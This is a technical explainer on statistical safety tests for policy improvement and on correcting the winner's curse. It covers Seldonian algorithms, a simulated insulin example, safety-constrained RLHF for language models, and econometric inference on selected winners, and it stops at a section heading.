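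Each test therefore has an error probability of at most δ, but the errors can add up. The 2015 paper put the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. This was a mistake, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected to

min{1, kδ}.

With δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% for ten rounds and reaches 100% at twenty, after which it guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 40% for ten rounds. Thomas notes that nobody had shown whether the smaller limit holds for DAEDALUS, whose tests share the same selection data. An organisation that plans ten rounds can keep the total at or below 5% by using δ = 0.005 in each.

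Emptying the test set makes it harder for the next candidate to pass, because it can be tested only on new data. A variant called DAEDALUS2 keeps all the test data, so the test set grows with every round, but the exact guarantee then holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small, since old test data influence later candidates only through the decision about which policy runs next. They expect the concentration inequality to be conservative enough to outweigh this bias.

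The experiments with repeated improvement used DAEDALUS2, while the theory covers DAEDALUS. On mountain car, DAEDALUS2 reached an average return between 0.70 and 0.86 after 200 trajectories with the two approximate bounds, compared with about 0.60 for a single round of improvement using the same number of trajectories. Each improved policy collected data that was more informative about even better policies.

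### The general framework and its toolkit

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) presents the general framework. It applies to all of machine learning, so the constraint might concern the fairness of a prediction instead of the value of a policy. The user specifies what counts as undesirable and how often it may happen, and the algorithm's designer is responsible for meeting that requirement. According to the UMass Amherst tutorial, any algorithm that meets the requirement is Seldonian, so no single method is "the" Seldonian algorithm.

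There is no agreed way to divide the data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses 80% of it for the safety test. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 60% in its example code, calls this "an arbitrary choice", and says the best split "remains an open question". An example on Seldonian ML, the website of a software toolkit for building these algorithms, also uses 60%.

Seldonian ML lists later research on reducing how much data the algorithms need, replacing importance weighting with models of the environment, protecting them against deliberately corrupted data, and checking the guarantees by computer.

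### A simulated insulin treatment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves it high, which damages health over time, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. Seldonian ML's *Example* uses the toolkit to adjust a formula for the dose before a meal:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF.

CR and CF are two numbers a doctor sets for each patient. In the example, the doctor begins with a range of 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF, and the behaviour policy picks values at random from these ranges each day. A candidate policy picks them from a smaller square within the same ranges. The main return penalises both high and low glucose, and a second return penalises only low glucose. The constraint is that the second return must be at least −5.4, its average under the original ranges. The safety test uses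 half the data and δ = 0.05.

The first version let the smaller region have any size and shape, and the search shrank it until it contained only a few of the logged days. This is another case of the winner's curse, since an estimate based on a few days can easily be far too high. Penalising small regions didn't fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the region's area at a third of the original.

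The experiment used 100 trials for each of ten amounts of data, up to 2,500 days. The algorithm began returning policies at about 15 days of data and was improving the main return with fewer than 50. It never returned a policy that violated the constraint, whereas a version without the constraint or the test sometimes did, even with up to 100 days of data. Zero violations in 100 trials is good evidence that the true rate was below the permitted 5%.

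However, the algorithm needed about 1,000 days of data, almost three years of records from one patient, to return a policy every time. The limit of −5.4 came from a separate simulation of 5,000 days, and no doctor would have such data for a new patient. The developers also chose a virtual patient whose glucose varied less than that of others in the simulator, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

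### Sending several candidates to the test

Choosing a single candidate is unreliable when only a fifth of the data is used for selection. In the earlier example, where one of ten candidates is worth 0.58 and the others 0.50, the organisation chooses and approves the best candidate only 59% of the time with this split. If it instead tests the top three with a Bonferroni correction, the best candidate passes 80% of the time. The correction makes the test harder to pass, but the best candidate is much more likely to be in the top three than to come first.

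CSPI-MT, which Cho and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to threshold policies, such as treating everyone whose score is above a cutoff. It keeps the 20/80 split and directly tests the difference between each candidate and the current policy. High Confidence Policy Improvement instead treats the current policy's value as known, so its test is too easy to pass if that value is an underestimate.

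The paper also describes a version called CSPI, which tests only one candidate. To choose it, CSPI multiplies each candidate's estimated gain by its estimated chance of passing and picks the one with the highest product. Suppose one candidate has an estimated gain of 0.060 and an expected standard error of 0.035 in the test, and another has a gain of 0.045 and a standard error of 0.015. High Confidence Policy Improvement would predict that both pass and choose the one with the larger gain. But the first candidate has only about a 53% chance of passing and the second has about 91%, so CSPI picks the second.

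CSPI-MT selects several cutoffs as follows:

1. It starts with the cutoff that is most likely to pass, even if the gain is small.
2. It considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains, beginning with those whose estimates are most strongly correlated with the first.
3. It adds a cutoff only if every cutoff selected so far would still be expected to pass after the correction for multiple testing.
4. It tests the selected cutoffs on the test set with a sup-t band, which makes a smaller correction when estimates are correlated.
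5. If several pass, it returns the one with the highest estimated gain on all the data.

The last step doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the bounds hold for all the tested cutoffs at once. As with any sup-t band, the guarantee is only approximate.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods in simulations and on data from a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people, who received job counselling from a public or private provider. At an error rate of 5%, both CSPI and CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as High Confidence Policy Improvement with a t-test in two simulations, and about 50% more often on the French data. At the strictest error rates, their average gain was at least four times as large.

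Much of this advantage probably comes from the estimator rather than from testing several candidates, because CSPI tests only one and still did far better than the older method. Both new methods use doubly robust estimates, while the older one uses importance weighting. CSPI-MT improved most on CSPI in a simulation where the score was only weakly related to who benefited and the treatment had no effect on many people. The version of the older algorithm with an exact guarantee never found an improvement, but Cho and colleagues had replaced its capped bound with Hoeffding's inequality, so the original might have done better.

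In another simulation, the current policy was the best available, so any change was a mistake. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a safety test stayed within the permitted error rates.

### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the context and the response is the action.

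Their method, HC-RLHF, uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The constraint is that the average cost must not exceed a threshold τ. During training, the language model has to meet a stricter condition:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

K is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the number of examples in each training step and is four times as large as in an ordinary confidence bound. The second depends on the number of prompts in the safety test and is twice as large. The two terms allow separately for noise in the training data and noise in the test, which the tutorial's doubled margin doesn't do. The algorithm then runs a single t-test on the trained model, using prompts reserved for that test, and returns the model only if an upper confidence bound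 on its average cost is low enough.

This test needs no importance weighting, because the trained model can write new responses to the test prompts and the cost model can score them. Without large weights to inflate the margin, a small test set may be enough. One experiment used 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test. But the guarantee concerns the cost model's scores, so the safety test will miss any kind of harm that the cost model misses.

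The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from comparisons, and its training depends only on the difference between two responses' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons don't determine which cost separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

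The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed and that prompts after deployment resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A long upper tail in the costs is more dangerous here than in High Confidence Policy Improvement. If a few responses are extremely harmful, a sample that contains none of them will have a low average and a small standard deviation, and the upper bound will be too low. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid the normal approximation if the costs had known limits.

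To check the guarantee, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times on resampled training sets of 1,000 examples, with δ = 0.10. None of the models violated the constraint. If the runs were independent, this would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 10%. But every candidate passed, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

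Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, which has no safety test, at five thresholds. Both met the three loosest thresholds, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest. With only one run per threshold, these results are weak evidence about failure rates. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

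A model that meets the constraint can still give harmful responses, because the constraint limits only the average cost. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, the cost model classified between 1% and 3% of the responses from HC-RLHF as unsafe.

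## Can the data that picked the winner also measure it?

A safety test works because its records played no part in choosing the policy, so the organisation has to choose on some of its data and measure on the rest. Economists and statisticians have developed an alternative that uses every record for both. The analyst picks the candidate with the highest estimate, then corrects that estimate for the bias that comes from picking the highest. The central paper for a finite list of candidates is *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023).

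The size of the correction depends on how close the top scores were. If the winner scored 0.54 and the runner-up 0.53, a little luck could have decided the result, but the winner would probably have won anyway if the runner-up had scored only 0.48.

### Correcting the winner's estimate

Suppose policy A wins with an estimate of x, the runner-up's estimate is r, and the candidates' errors are independent. Hold the other estimates fixed and imagine many logs in which only A's estimate varies. A wins whenever its estimate is above r. Among the logs in which it wins, its estimate therefore follows a normal distribution around A's true value V, with everything below r cut off. Statisticians call this a truncated normal distribution. The probability that A scores more than x, given that it won, is

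G(V) = Φ((V − x)/SE) / Φ((V − r)/SE).

The numerator is the probability that A scores above x, and the denominator is the probability that it scores above r.

The analyst doesn't know V but can solve for the value at which G equals ½. A policy with that value would, when it won, score above x half the time and below x half the time. This is the median-unbiased estimate, which is too high in half of all logs and too low in the other half. This holds because G at the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below ½ in half of all logs. Because G rises with V, the solution is above the true value in exactly those logs.

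In the running example, the standard error is 0.02. If the winner scores 0.54 and the runner-up scores 0.53, the corrected estimate for the winner is about 0.519. A policy worth 0.519 has a 28% chance of scoring above 0.53 and a 14% chance of scoring above 0.54, so half of the scores that beat the runner-up would also exceed 0.54. If the runner-up scores 0.48 instead, the corrected estimate is still about 0.540. A policy worth 0.540 would beat 0.48 almost every time, so winning is little evidence that its score was lucky.

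The same formula gives a confidence interval. The ends of the 95% conditional interval are the values at which G equals 0.025 and 0.975. For a winner at 0.54, the results are:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate | 95% conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.540 | 0.499 to 0.579 |
| 0.50 | 0.539 | 0.493 to 0.579 |
| 0.52 | 0.534 | 0.461 to 0.579 |
| 0.53 | 0.519 | 0.390 to 0.576 |
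| 0.535 | 0.489 | 0.244 to 0.571 |

The ordinary interval, which ignores the selection, runs from 0.501 to 0.579 in every row.

The one-sided lower bound at δ = 0.05 is the value at which G equals 0.05. It is 0.506 with the runner-up at 0.48 and 0.418 with the runner-up at 0.53, so the organisation would replace its current policy only in the first case. A Bonferroni correction for ten candidates gives 0.488 in both cases, so the organisation would keep its current policy each time. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula for G, so a long list matters only because it makes a close runner-up more likely.

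The winner's corrected estimate can be lower than the runner-up's uncorrected one, as in the last two rows, but that isn't a reason to deploy the runner-up. Andrews and colleagues warn that an analyst who changes the choice after seeing the corrected figures is using a different selection rule, which needs its own correction.

### Why near ties make the interval so wide

When the runner-up is at 0.53, the conditional interval is more than twice as wide as the ordinary one, and nearly all the extra width is at the bottom. A policy worth only 0.40 would almost never score above 0.53, but when it did, it would also score above 0.54 about 3% of the time. That is more than the 2.5% cutoff, so 0.40 stays in the interval. The method uses only logs in which the policy won, so it can't take into account how unlikely such a win would be.

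Almost any poor policy that happened to win would probably have an estimate just above the cut-off, so such an estimate suggests that the true value is low but doesn't show how low. The interval can be so wide near a tie that its average width is infinite, so Andrews and colleagues report median widths in their simulations.

### Correlated estimates and other ways of choosing

Candidates scored on the same log usually have correlated errors, and this changes the cut-off. If A's estimate had been lower, the runner-up's estimate would probably have been lower too, so A could have lost more ground and still won. With equal standard errors and a correlation of ρ between every pair of candidates, the general formula of Andrews and colleagues puts the cut-off at

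x − (x − r)/(1 − ρ).

For a winner at 0.54 and a runner-up at 0.53, the cut-off falls from 0.53 to 0.52 to 0.44 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9. The corrected estimate rises from 0.519 to 0.534 to 0.540. A lead of 0.01 is much stronger evidence of a real difference when the errors in the two policies' estimates are highly correlated.

The analyst can also choose a policy on one quantity and measure another, such as picking the policy with the best overall result and then estimating how well it works for older patients. The method also covers choosing the policy with the largest t-statistic. If the organisation reports a winner only when its estimate beats a fixed threshold, the analyst treats the threshold as an extra candidate. With a threshold of 0.50 and a runner-up at 0.48, the cut-off is 0.50.

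### This winner, or winners on average

The conditional interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whichever policy wins. A weaker guarantee requires this only on average over the policies that might have won.

Suppose policy A has a true value of 0.50 and policy B has a true value of 0.40, and the errors in their estimates are independent. B has the higher estimate in about one log in 5,000, and in those logs its estimate averages around 0.45. An interval that is valid only on average may miss B's true value in most of those logs, because they are too rare to noticeably affect its overall coverage rate. A conditional interval must cover B's true value at the stated rate even among the logs where B is chosen.

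The guarantee an organisation needs depends on its question. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical trial. Someone asking how well drug A works, given that it won, needs the conditional guarantee, while someone asking how well the winning treatment works, whichever it is, may need only the average one. Andrews and colleagues recommend the average guarantee by default, but would use the conditional one when only some results matter, for instance because only some candidates could realistically be deployed.

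### Projection and hybrid intervals

The simplest interval with the average guarantee is the projection interval, which is the winner's interval from a two-sided sup-t band. For independent errors at the 95% level, the multiplier is about 2.24 for two candidates, 2.80 for ten and 3.28 for 50, compared with 1.96 for a single policy. This interval stays wide even when the winner is far ahead, but it remains valid however the analyst chose from the list.

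The hybrid interval of Andrews and colleagues combines the two approaches:

1. The analyst computes a projection interval at a very high level, such as 99.5%.
2. The analyst repeats the conditional calculation, now assuming both that the policy won and that its true value lies inside the projection interval. This rules out the extremely low values that make conditional intervals so wide.
3. To allow for the 0.5% chance that this assumption is wrong, the analyst sets the level of the second calculation at about 95.5%. Multiplying 0.995 by 0.955 gives the required 0.95.

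With ten candidates, independent errors and a winner at 0.54, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Runner-up at 0.53 | Runner-up at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ignores selection) | 0.501 to 0.579 | 0.501 to 0.579 |
| Projection | 0.484 to 0.596 | 0.484 to 0.596 |
| Conditional | 0.390 to 0.576 | 0.499 to 0.579 |
| Hybrid | 0.471 to 0.577 | 0.498 to 0.580 |

The hybrid interval is close to the ordinary one when there is a clear winner, and it is never wider than the 99.5% projection interval. The method also gives a corrected estimate, 0.519 in the first case and 0.540 in the second. That estimate is not exactly median-unbiased, but its chance of being too high is within 0.25 percentage points of 50%. However, the hybrid interval loses the conditional guarantee.

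### A job-training programme that didn't replicate

JOBSTART was a randomised trial of training and job placement for young high school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. At one site, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned an estimated $6,547 more than the control group over the third and fourth years. No other site had a statistically significant effect. The government then tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

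The winner's curse is an obvious candidate explanation. Andrews and colleagues first simulated how much it could distort the results of a trial like this. Because noise makes estimates vary more than the true effects do, they assumed that the true effects varied between sites by a little over half as much as the estimates did. The winning site's estimate was too high in 85% to 90% of the simulations, typically by nearly $2,000. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

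In the same simulations, using half the data to choose a site and the other half to estimate its effect removed the bias but led to worse choices. The true effect at the selected site was $514 lower on average, or about 26%. The trial had only about 70 to 250 participants per site, so halving the data made it much harder to find the best site.

The researchers then applied the corrections to the actual results:

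| Method | Estimate for San Jose | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $6,544 | $3,485 to $9,478 |
| Hybrid | $6,545 | $3,420 to $9,538 |
| Projection | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 |

The corrections barely changed the estimate because San Jose was about three standard errors ahead of the runner-up, Atlanta, the same distance as between 0.54 and 0.48 in the running example. The simulations show what to expect before seeing the results, when a close contest is likely, but here the gap turned out to be wide.

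Andrews and colleagues also calculated what the replication should have found if the programme had worked equally well at the new sites. Allowing for noise in both studies, the hybrid method put the result between $2,531 and $10,529. The actual result, a loss of $1,135, is far below this range, so the winner's curse can't explain the failure on its own. Other explanations include San Jose's close links with local employers, which the new sites may not have been able to copy.

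One weakness is that the original report didn't give standard errors for individual sites, so the researchers had to estimate them from its other results under restrictive assumptions. The conclusion would change only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large, but errors that large would contradict the significance level reported for San Jose. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*, reached the same conclusion when they modelled the selection as based on statistical significance.

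The correction can matter much more in other data. In an earlier version of their paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) studied an experiment on charitable giving that tested several offers to match people's donations. The corrected estimates for the best offer were below the ordinary confidence interval.

### Choosing neighbourhoods

The second application in *Inference on Winners* concerns where families with housing vouchers should move. Researchers had estimated economic mobility for small areas across the United States, called census tracts. They measured it as the average income rank, from 0 to 100, that children from poorer families reached as adults. A programme in Seattle encouraged families to move to tracts with high estimates.

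Andrews and colleagues imagined similar programmes in the 50 largest commuting zones, areas where people live and work. In each zone they selected the third of tracts with the highest estimates and asked how much higher mobility was there than in the tracts where voucher families already lived. The table gives averages over the 50 zones, in percentile points.

| Method | Estimated gain | Width of 95% interval |
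|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 19 to 21 |
| Projection | 12.25 (not corrected) | 6.2 |

The ranges appear because the paper gives slightly different averages in two places.

The hybrid correction removes about a sixth of the estimated gain, but the rest is still large, and the hybrid interval is above zero in all 50 zones. The conditional interval includes zero in 22 of them. The intervals differ because of near ties. The winner here is a set of tracts, and swapping one borderline tract for another produces a rival set with almost the same average.

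Andrews and colleagues argue that the average guarantee is the right one for this problem because the aim is to evaluate this way of choosing tracts rather than one particular set. In simulations based on the same data, the ordinary intervals contained the true gain far less than 95% of the time in every zone, while the hybrid intervals contained it very close to 95% of the time.

A group of tracts can be clearly better than average even if nobody can say which tract is best. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh compared individual tracts and generally could not show that a high-ranked one was better than a low-ranked one. Similarly, an organisation might have good evidence that its ten top-ranked policies are better than the rest on average, but little evidence about how to rank those ten.

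### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the candidates' values are likely to be before seeing the log. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, the estimate for each policy becomes

m + [τ²/(τ² + SE²)] · (V̂(π) − m).

This pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls noisier estimates further. With m = 0.50 and τ = 0.02, a winner estimated at 0.54 with a standard error of 0.02 shrinks to 0.52.

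If the prior is right, the analyst doesn't need to correct any further for having picked the winner. The log already determines which policy won, so knowing the winner adds no information beyond the log. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) makes the same point about companies that add up the benefits of features they launched after randomised tests. The overstatement in their total disappears if their prior beliefs about the true effects are correct.

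But the shrunken estimate depends heavily on τ. The winner's estimate of 0.54 shrinks to 0.508 if τ is 0.01 and to 0.532 if it is 0.04. The guarantee also holds only on average over values drawn from the prior. Suppose the analyst uses τ = 0.02 and 100 candidates with independent errors are all worth exactly 0.50. The highest estimate averages 0.550 and shrinks to 0.525, which is still 0.025 too high. If one policy is instead worth 0.60, its estimate shrinks to 0.55 on average, which is 0.05 too low.

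Empirical Bayes methods estimate m and τ from the candidates themselves. With 100 equally good candidates, the estimates would vary no more than noise would explain, so the analyst would estimate τ as close to zero and shrink every estimate almost all the way to m. The method needs many candidates, and Andrews and colleagues doubt that 13 training sites would be enough. It also needs a prior whose shape matches the distribution of true values. In their neighbourhood simulations, 95% empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior contained the true gain less than 1% of the time in some zones and over 80% in others. The intervals tended to do worse where the true values were further from a normal distribution.

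Unlike the other corrections, shrinkage can change which policy wins. In the earlier example with 50 candidates close to the behaviour policy and 50 worse, noisier ones further away, the highest estimate averaged 0.522 in the close group and 0.560 in the far group. With m = 0.50 and τ = 0.02, these shrink to 0.518 and 0.512, so the organisation would more often choose from the better group. An analyst who doesn't trust the prior can still use it to choose and then apply the conditional or hybrid method to the winner. Those methods are valid even if the prior is wrong, as long as the analyst fixed the prior in advance.

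### Many covariates and several winners

The corrections so far take the estimates and their standard errors as given. But when policies weren't assigned at random, analysts often adjust for differences between the people who received them, sometimes using hundreds of variables, which makes ordinary standard errors unreliable. In *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use standard errors designed for cases where the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of records but stays smaller. To correct for selection, they simulate new sets of estimates around the actual ones and rank the policies again in each set.

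They applied this correction to fundraising letters that asked for different amounts. The second-best approach was to ask donors for 25% more than their largest past gift. After the correction, the estimate fell only slightly, but there was no longer enough evidence that the approach worked.

An organisation may also want estimates for several winners, perhaps because it plans to test the top five in a live trial. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) corrects the estimates in league tables, which tend to be too high near the top and too low near the bottom. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh construct intervals that hold for all the selected policies at once. They use confidence bounds on the differences between the candidates' true values to identify which candidates could plausibly have reached the top ranks, then make the intervals wide enough for the worst case within those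 bounds. In simulations, these intervals were up to 27% shorter than projection intervals.

### Is it better to widen the interval or move it?

Locally simultaneous inference, which Zrnic and Fithian published in 2024, is related to the projection interval but less conservative. It uses a small part of the error probability to rule out candidates that had no realistic chance of winning, and corrects only for the rest. Suppose it uses 0.005 of a total of 0.05 and leaves three of 100 candidates. A Bonferroni correction for those three at 0.045 has a multiplier of 2.17, compared with 3.29 for all 100 at 0.05. The 0.005 covers the risk of ruling out a candidate wrongly. Ignoring low-scoring candidates without that allowance would be invalid, as in the earlier example in which an analyst dropped 95 of 100.

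Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, criticise all methods that centre the interval on the winner's estimate and widen it. The interval has to be wide enough to make up for being centred too high.

They tested this on selection with added noise. One version of their alternative is easy to describe in the running example:

1. The analyst draws a random number for each candidate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02.
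2. The analyst adds these numbers to the estimates and picks the candidate with the highest total.
3. The analyst subtracts the winner's random number from its original estimate.

If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the result in the last step is independent of the totals used to pick the winner, so it is unbiased and an ordinary confidence interval around it is valid. Its standard error is 0.028. Splitting the records in half would give the same standard error and an equally noisy choice. Adding less noise would improve the choice but make the final estimate less precise.

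In their main comparison, Perry and colleagues used a different distribution for the noise and compared the alternative with an existing widening method. Both methods selected the winner in the same way, and all the true values were equal. The alternative gave much narrower intervals in every setting. With 100 candidates, its intervals were narrower on average than the narrowest possible interval centred on the winner's original estimate. But in two other problems, one of them choosing variables for a regression, the narrowest possible widened interval did better than the alternative, although nobody knows how to compute it in practice.

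### Choosing with a little randomness

Bakshi and colleagues also add randomness to the choice, but they try to keep the choice almost as good as picking the highest estimate. To choose one of K candidates, their method selects candidate k with a probability proportional to

exp(V̂(π_k) / (τ · s)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimates across the candidates, and τ now controls how random the choice is. With τ = q/ln K, the chosen candidate's estimate is on average at most q · s below the highest. For example, with ten candidates, s = 0.02 and q = 1, a candidate at 0.54 is about three times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.53, and 1,000 times as likely as one at 0.48.

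This replaces the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's estimate with a gradual one. Because a policy slightly behind could still have been chosen, a narrow win no longer puts the estimate at the edge of a truncated distribution. The analyst multiplies the normal density by the known probability of selection and computes the interval from the result. The interval is valid conditional on the chosen policy, and it doesn't become extremely wide near ties.

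The researchers compared methods in four kinds of simulation, selecting three winners each time. Intervals based on the truncated normal distribution were 18.5% to 452.5% longer than the researchers' own. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar length but led to much worse choices of winners. The researchers' intervals were also at most as long as those from a 2025 method by Zrnic and Fithian that offers only the average guarantee.

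These simulations judged the choice by the estimated values rather than the true ones. The organisation must also accept that the random draw will sometimes select a candidate with a lower score. It has to draw once and keep the result, because redrawing until a favourite wins would bring back the selection problem.

### Using these methods with importance weights

Andrews and colleagues assume that the estimates are jointly normal with a known covariance matrix, which contains each estimate's variance and the covariance between every pair. In practice, approximate normality and estimated covariances are enough. As with the sup-t band, neither is reliable if a few records have very large weights.

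When the top candidates are nearly tied, the conditional method is especially sensitive to errors in the normal approximation. With the runner-up at 0.53, the lower end of the interval is 0.390, and computing it requires comparing the probabilities of errors of 7.0 and 7.5 standard errors. No one can check from a real log whether the normal approximation holds for errors that large. The hybrid method is less sensitive because, with ten candidates, it ignores errors larger than about 3.5 standard errors.

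The large-sample theory also requires that no two candidates have almost perfectly correlated estimates. Two checkpoints that choose the same action in nearly every situation could violate this condition, so keeping only one of them is sensible. None of these methods corrects the bias from a faulty reward model.

The conditional and hybrid methods require a list of candidates fixed in advance and a known rule for choosing among them. An analyst who rejects the top scorer because its result looks suspicious has changed the rule, and only the projection interval remains valid. A search program that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next has no fixed list. The theory also assumes the number of candidates stays the same as the log grows, so it doesn't cover a policy with a threshold that can take any value.

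## What if the policy is optimised over a whole class of rules?

Many organisations don't start from a list of candidates. A job-training agency, for example, might want to admit applicants according to their education and past earnings, and be willing to consider any rule of the form

treat if β₀ + β₁ · education + β₂ · earnings > 0.

The three coefficients can take any values, so this class contains infinitely many rules, too many for a Bonferroni correction or the hybrid intervals for winners.

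In 2018 the economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov studied the obvious approach, which they called empirical welfare maximization. The analyst estimates the value of every rule in the class and chooses the rule with the highest estimate. Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, writes the estimated gain over treating nobody as

(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢtᵢ/e(xᵢ) − yᵢ(1 − tᵢ)/(1 − e(xᵢ)) ] · 1{xᵢ ∈ G}.

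Here G is the set of people the rule treats, y is the outcome, t is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others, and e(x) is the probability that the behaviour policy treats someone with characteristics x. The last factor is 1 for people in G and 0 for everyone else. The formula uses importance weighting again. Each bracket is an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect for people like person i, but it is very noisy because it uses a single outcome.

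### How large is an infinite class?

An infinite class of rules can make only finitely many different sets of decisions about the people in a log. If an analyst plots 10,000 people by education and earnings, a straight line can divide them into treated and untreated in at most 99,990,002 ways. Two lines that divide them the same way get the same estimate, so for this log the infinite class behaves like a list of about 100 million candidates. If the errors are normal and the analyst takes these 10,000 people as given, the earlier limit of √(2 ln K) applies, so the largest error averages at most 6.1 times the largest standard error.

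The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this kind of flexibility as the largest number of people for whom a class can produce every possible combination of decisions. The class "treat if the risk score is above t" has a VC dimension of 1, because it can treat or not treat any one person but can't treat the lower-scoring of two people without also treating the other. Straight lines in two variables have a VC dimension of 3. They can divide three people at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four people allows all 16. If the four are at the corners of a square, for example, no line can separate one diagonally opposite pair from the other.

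With d variables, linear rules have a VC dimension of at most d + 1. Ye also gives a figure for decision trees, which split people repeatedly by cut-offs such as "earnings below $5,000". For trees with up to L successive splits, the VC dimension grows roughly as 2^L · log d.

A class with VC dimension v can divide n people in at most (n + 1)^v ways. The logarithm of this number is v · ln(n + 1), which suggests errors of order √(v ln n / n). Many of the divisions are nearly identical, and a sharper argument that takes this into account removes the ln n. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound on the expected regret is

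E[V(π*) − V(π̂)] ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n),

where π* is the best rule in the class, π̂ is the chosen one, M is the range of the outcomes, and C is a constant. The behaviour policy must treat everyone with a probability between κ and 1 − κ. Kitagawa and Tetenov also proved that no other method can beat the rate √(v/n) in the worst case.

Without some limit on the class, the search can select a rule with an impossibly high estimated value. Suppose every record in the two-action log had a serial number, and the class allowed any rule based on serial numbers. One such rule copies the recorded action in every case, so its weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for A and 1/0.2 = 5 for B. Its estimated value averages 0.8 × 1.25 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 5 × 0.70 = 1.15, even though no reward exceeds 1 and the best real policy is worth 0.70.

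### A good rule with an inflated estimate

The regret bound doesn't limit the error in the chosen rule's estimate, so the rule can be a good choice and still have an inflated estimate, as with a finite list.

Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone. The log divides people into J equally large groups, and a rule may treat any combination of groups, so the class has 2^J rules and a VC dimension of J. The estimated gain from treating everyone has a standard error of 0.02. Empirical welfare maximization treats every group whose estimated effect happens to be positive. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.02 × √J, and the positive part of a normal error averages 0.4 standard errors. Averaged over the groups, the estimated gain is therefore

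0.4 × 0.02 × √J.

The overestimate comes to 0.016 for 4 groups, 0.040 for 25 and 0.080 for 100. Every rule is equally good, so the true gain and the regret are always zero. The overestimate grows with √(v/n), the same rate as in the regret bound.

### Choosing how large the class should be

A larger class may contain a better rule, but the analyst is less likely to find it. In 2021 Eric Mbakop and Max Tabord-Meehan proposed penalised welfare maximization to balance the two. The analyst lines up classes of increasing size, such as decision trees with one, two and three levels of splits, and finds the rule with the highest estimate in each. The analyst then picks the class for which

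estimated value of its best-looking rule − penalty for the class

is highest. The penalty should be about as large as the overestimate that searching the class creates.

A holdout penalty measures the overestimate directly. The analyst finds each class's best-looking rule on one part of the data, scores it again on the rest, and uses the drop in its score as the penalty. In the example with 100 groups and an even split, the estimated gain averages 0.113 on the first half and zero on the second, so the penalty averages 0.113 and cancels the whole apparent gain. Subtracting the penalty leaves the held-out score, so the analyst chooses the class whose rule scores best on the held-out data. As with cross-validation, the winning score is still somewhat too high as a forecast.

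A complexity penalty does not require splitting the data. The analyst randomly flips the signs of people's estimated effects, which destroys any real pattern, and records the largest gain that any rule in the class still appears to achieve. The penalty is twice the average of this gain over repeated flips. In the example with 100 groups, it would be about 0.16, twice the actual overestimate, so this option is more cautious here.

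Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan proved that the regret of the selected rule is close to the best compromise between the penalty and the value lost by using a smaller class, even if the analyst doesn't know that compromise in advance. Their method also covers some classes with no finite VC dimension. One example is the class of all rules that treat people whose earnings are below a cut-off, where the cut-off can be any decreasing function of a continuous measure of education.

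### The job-training results

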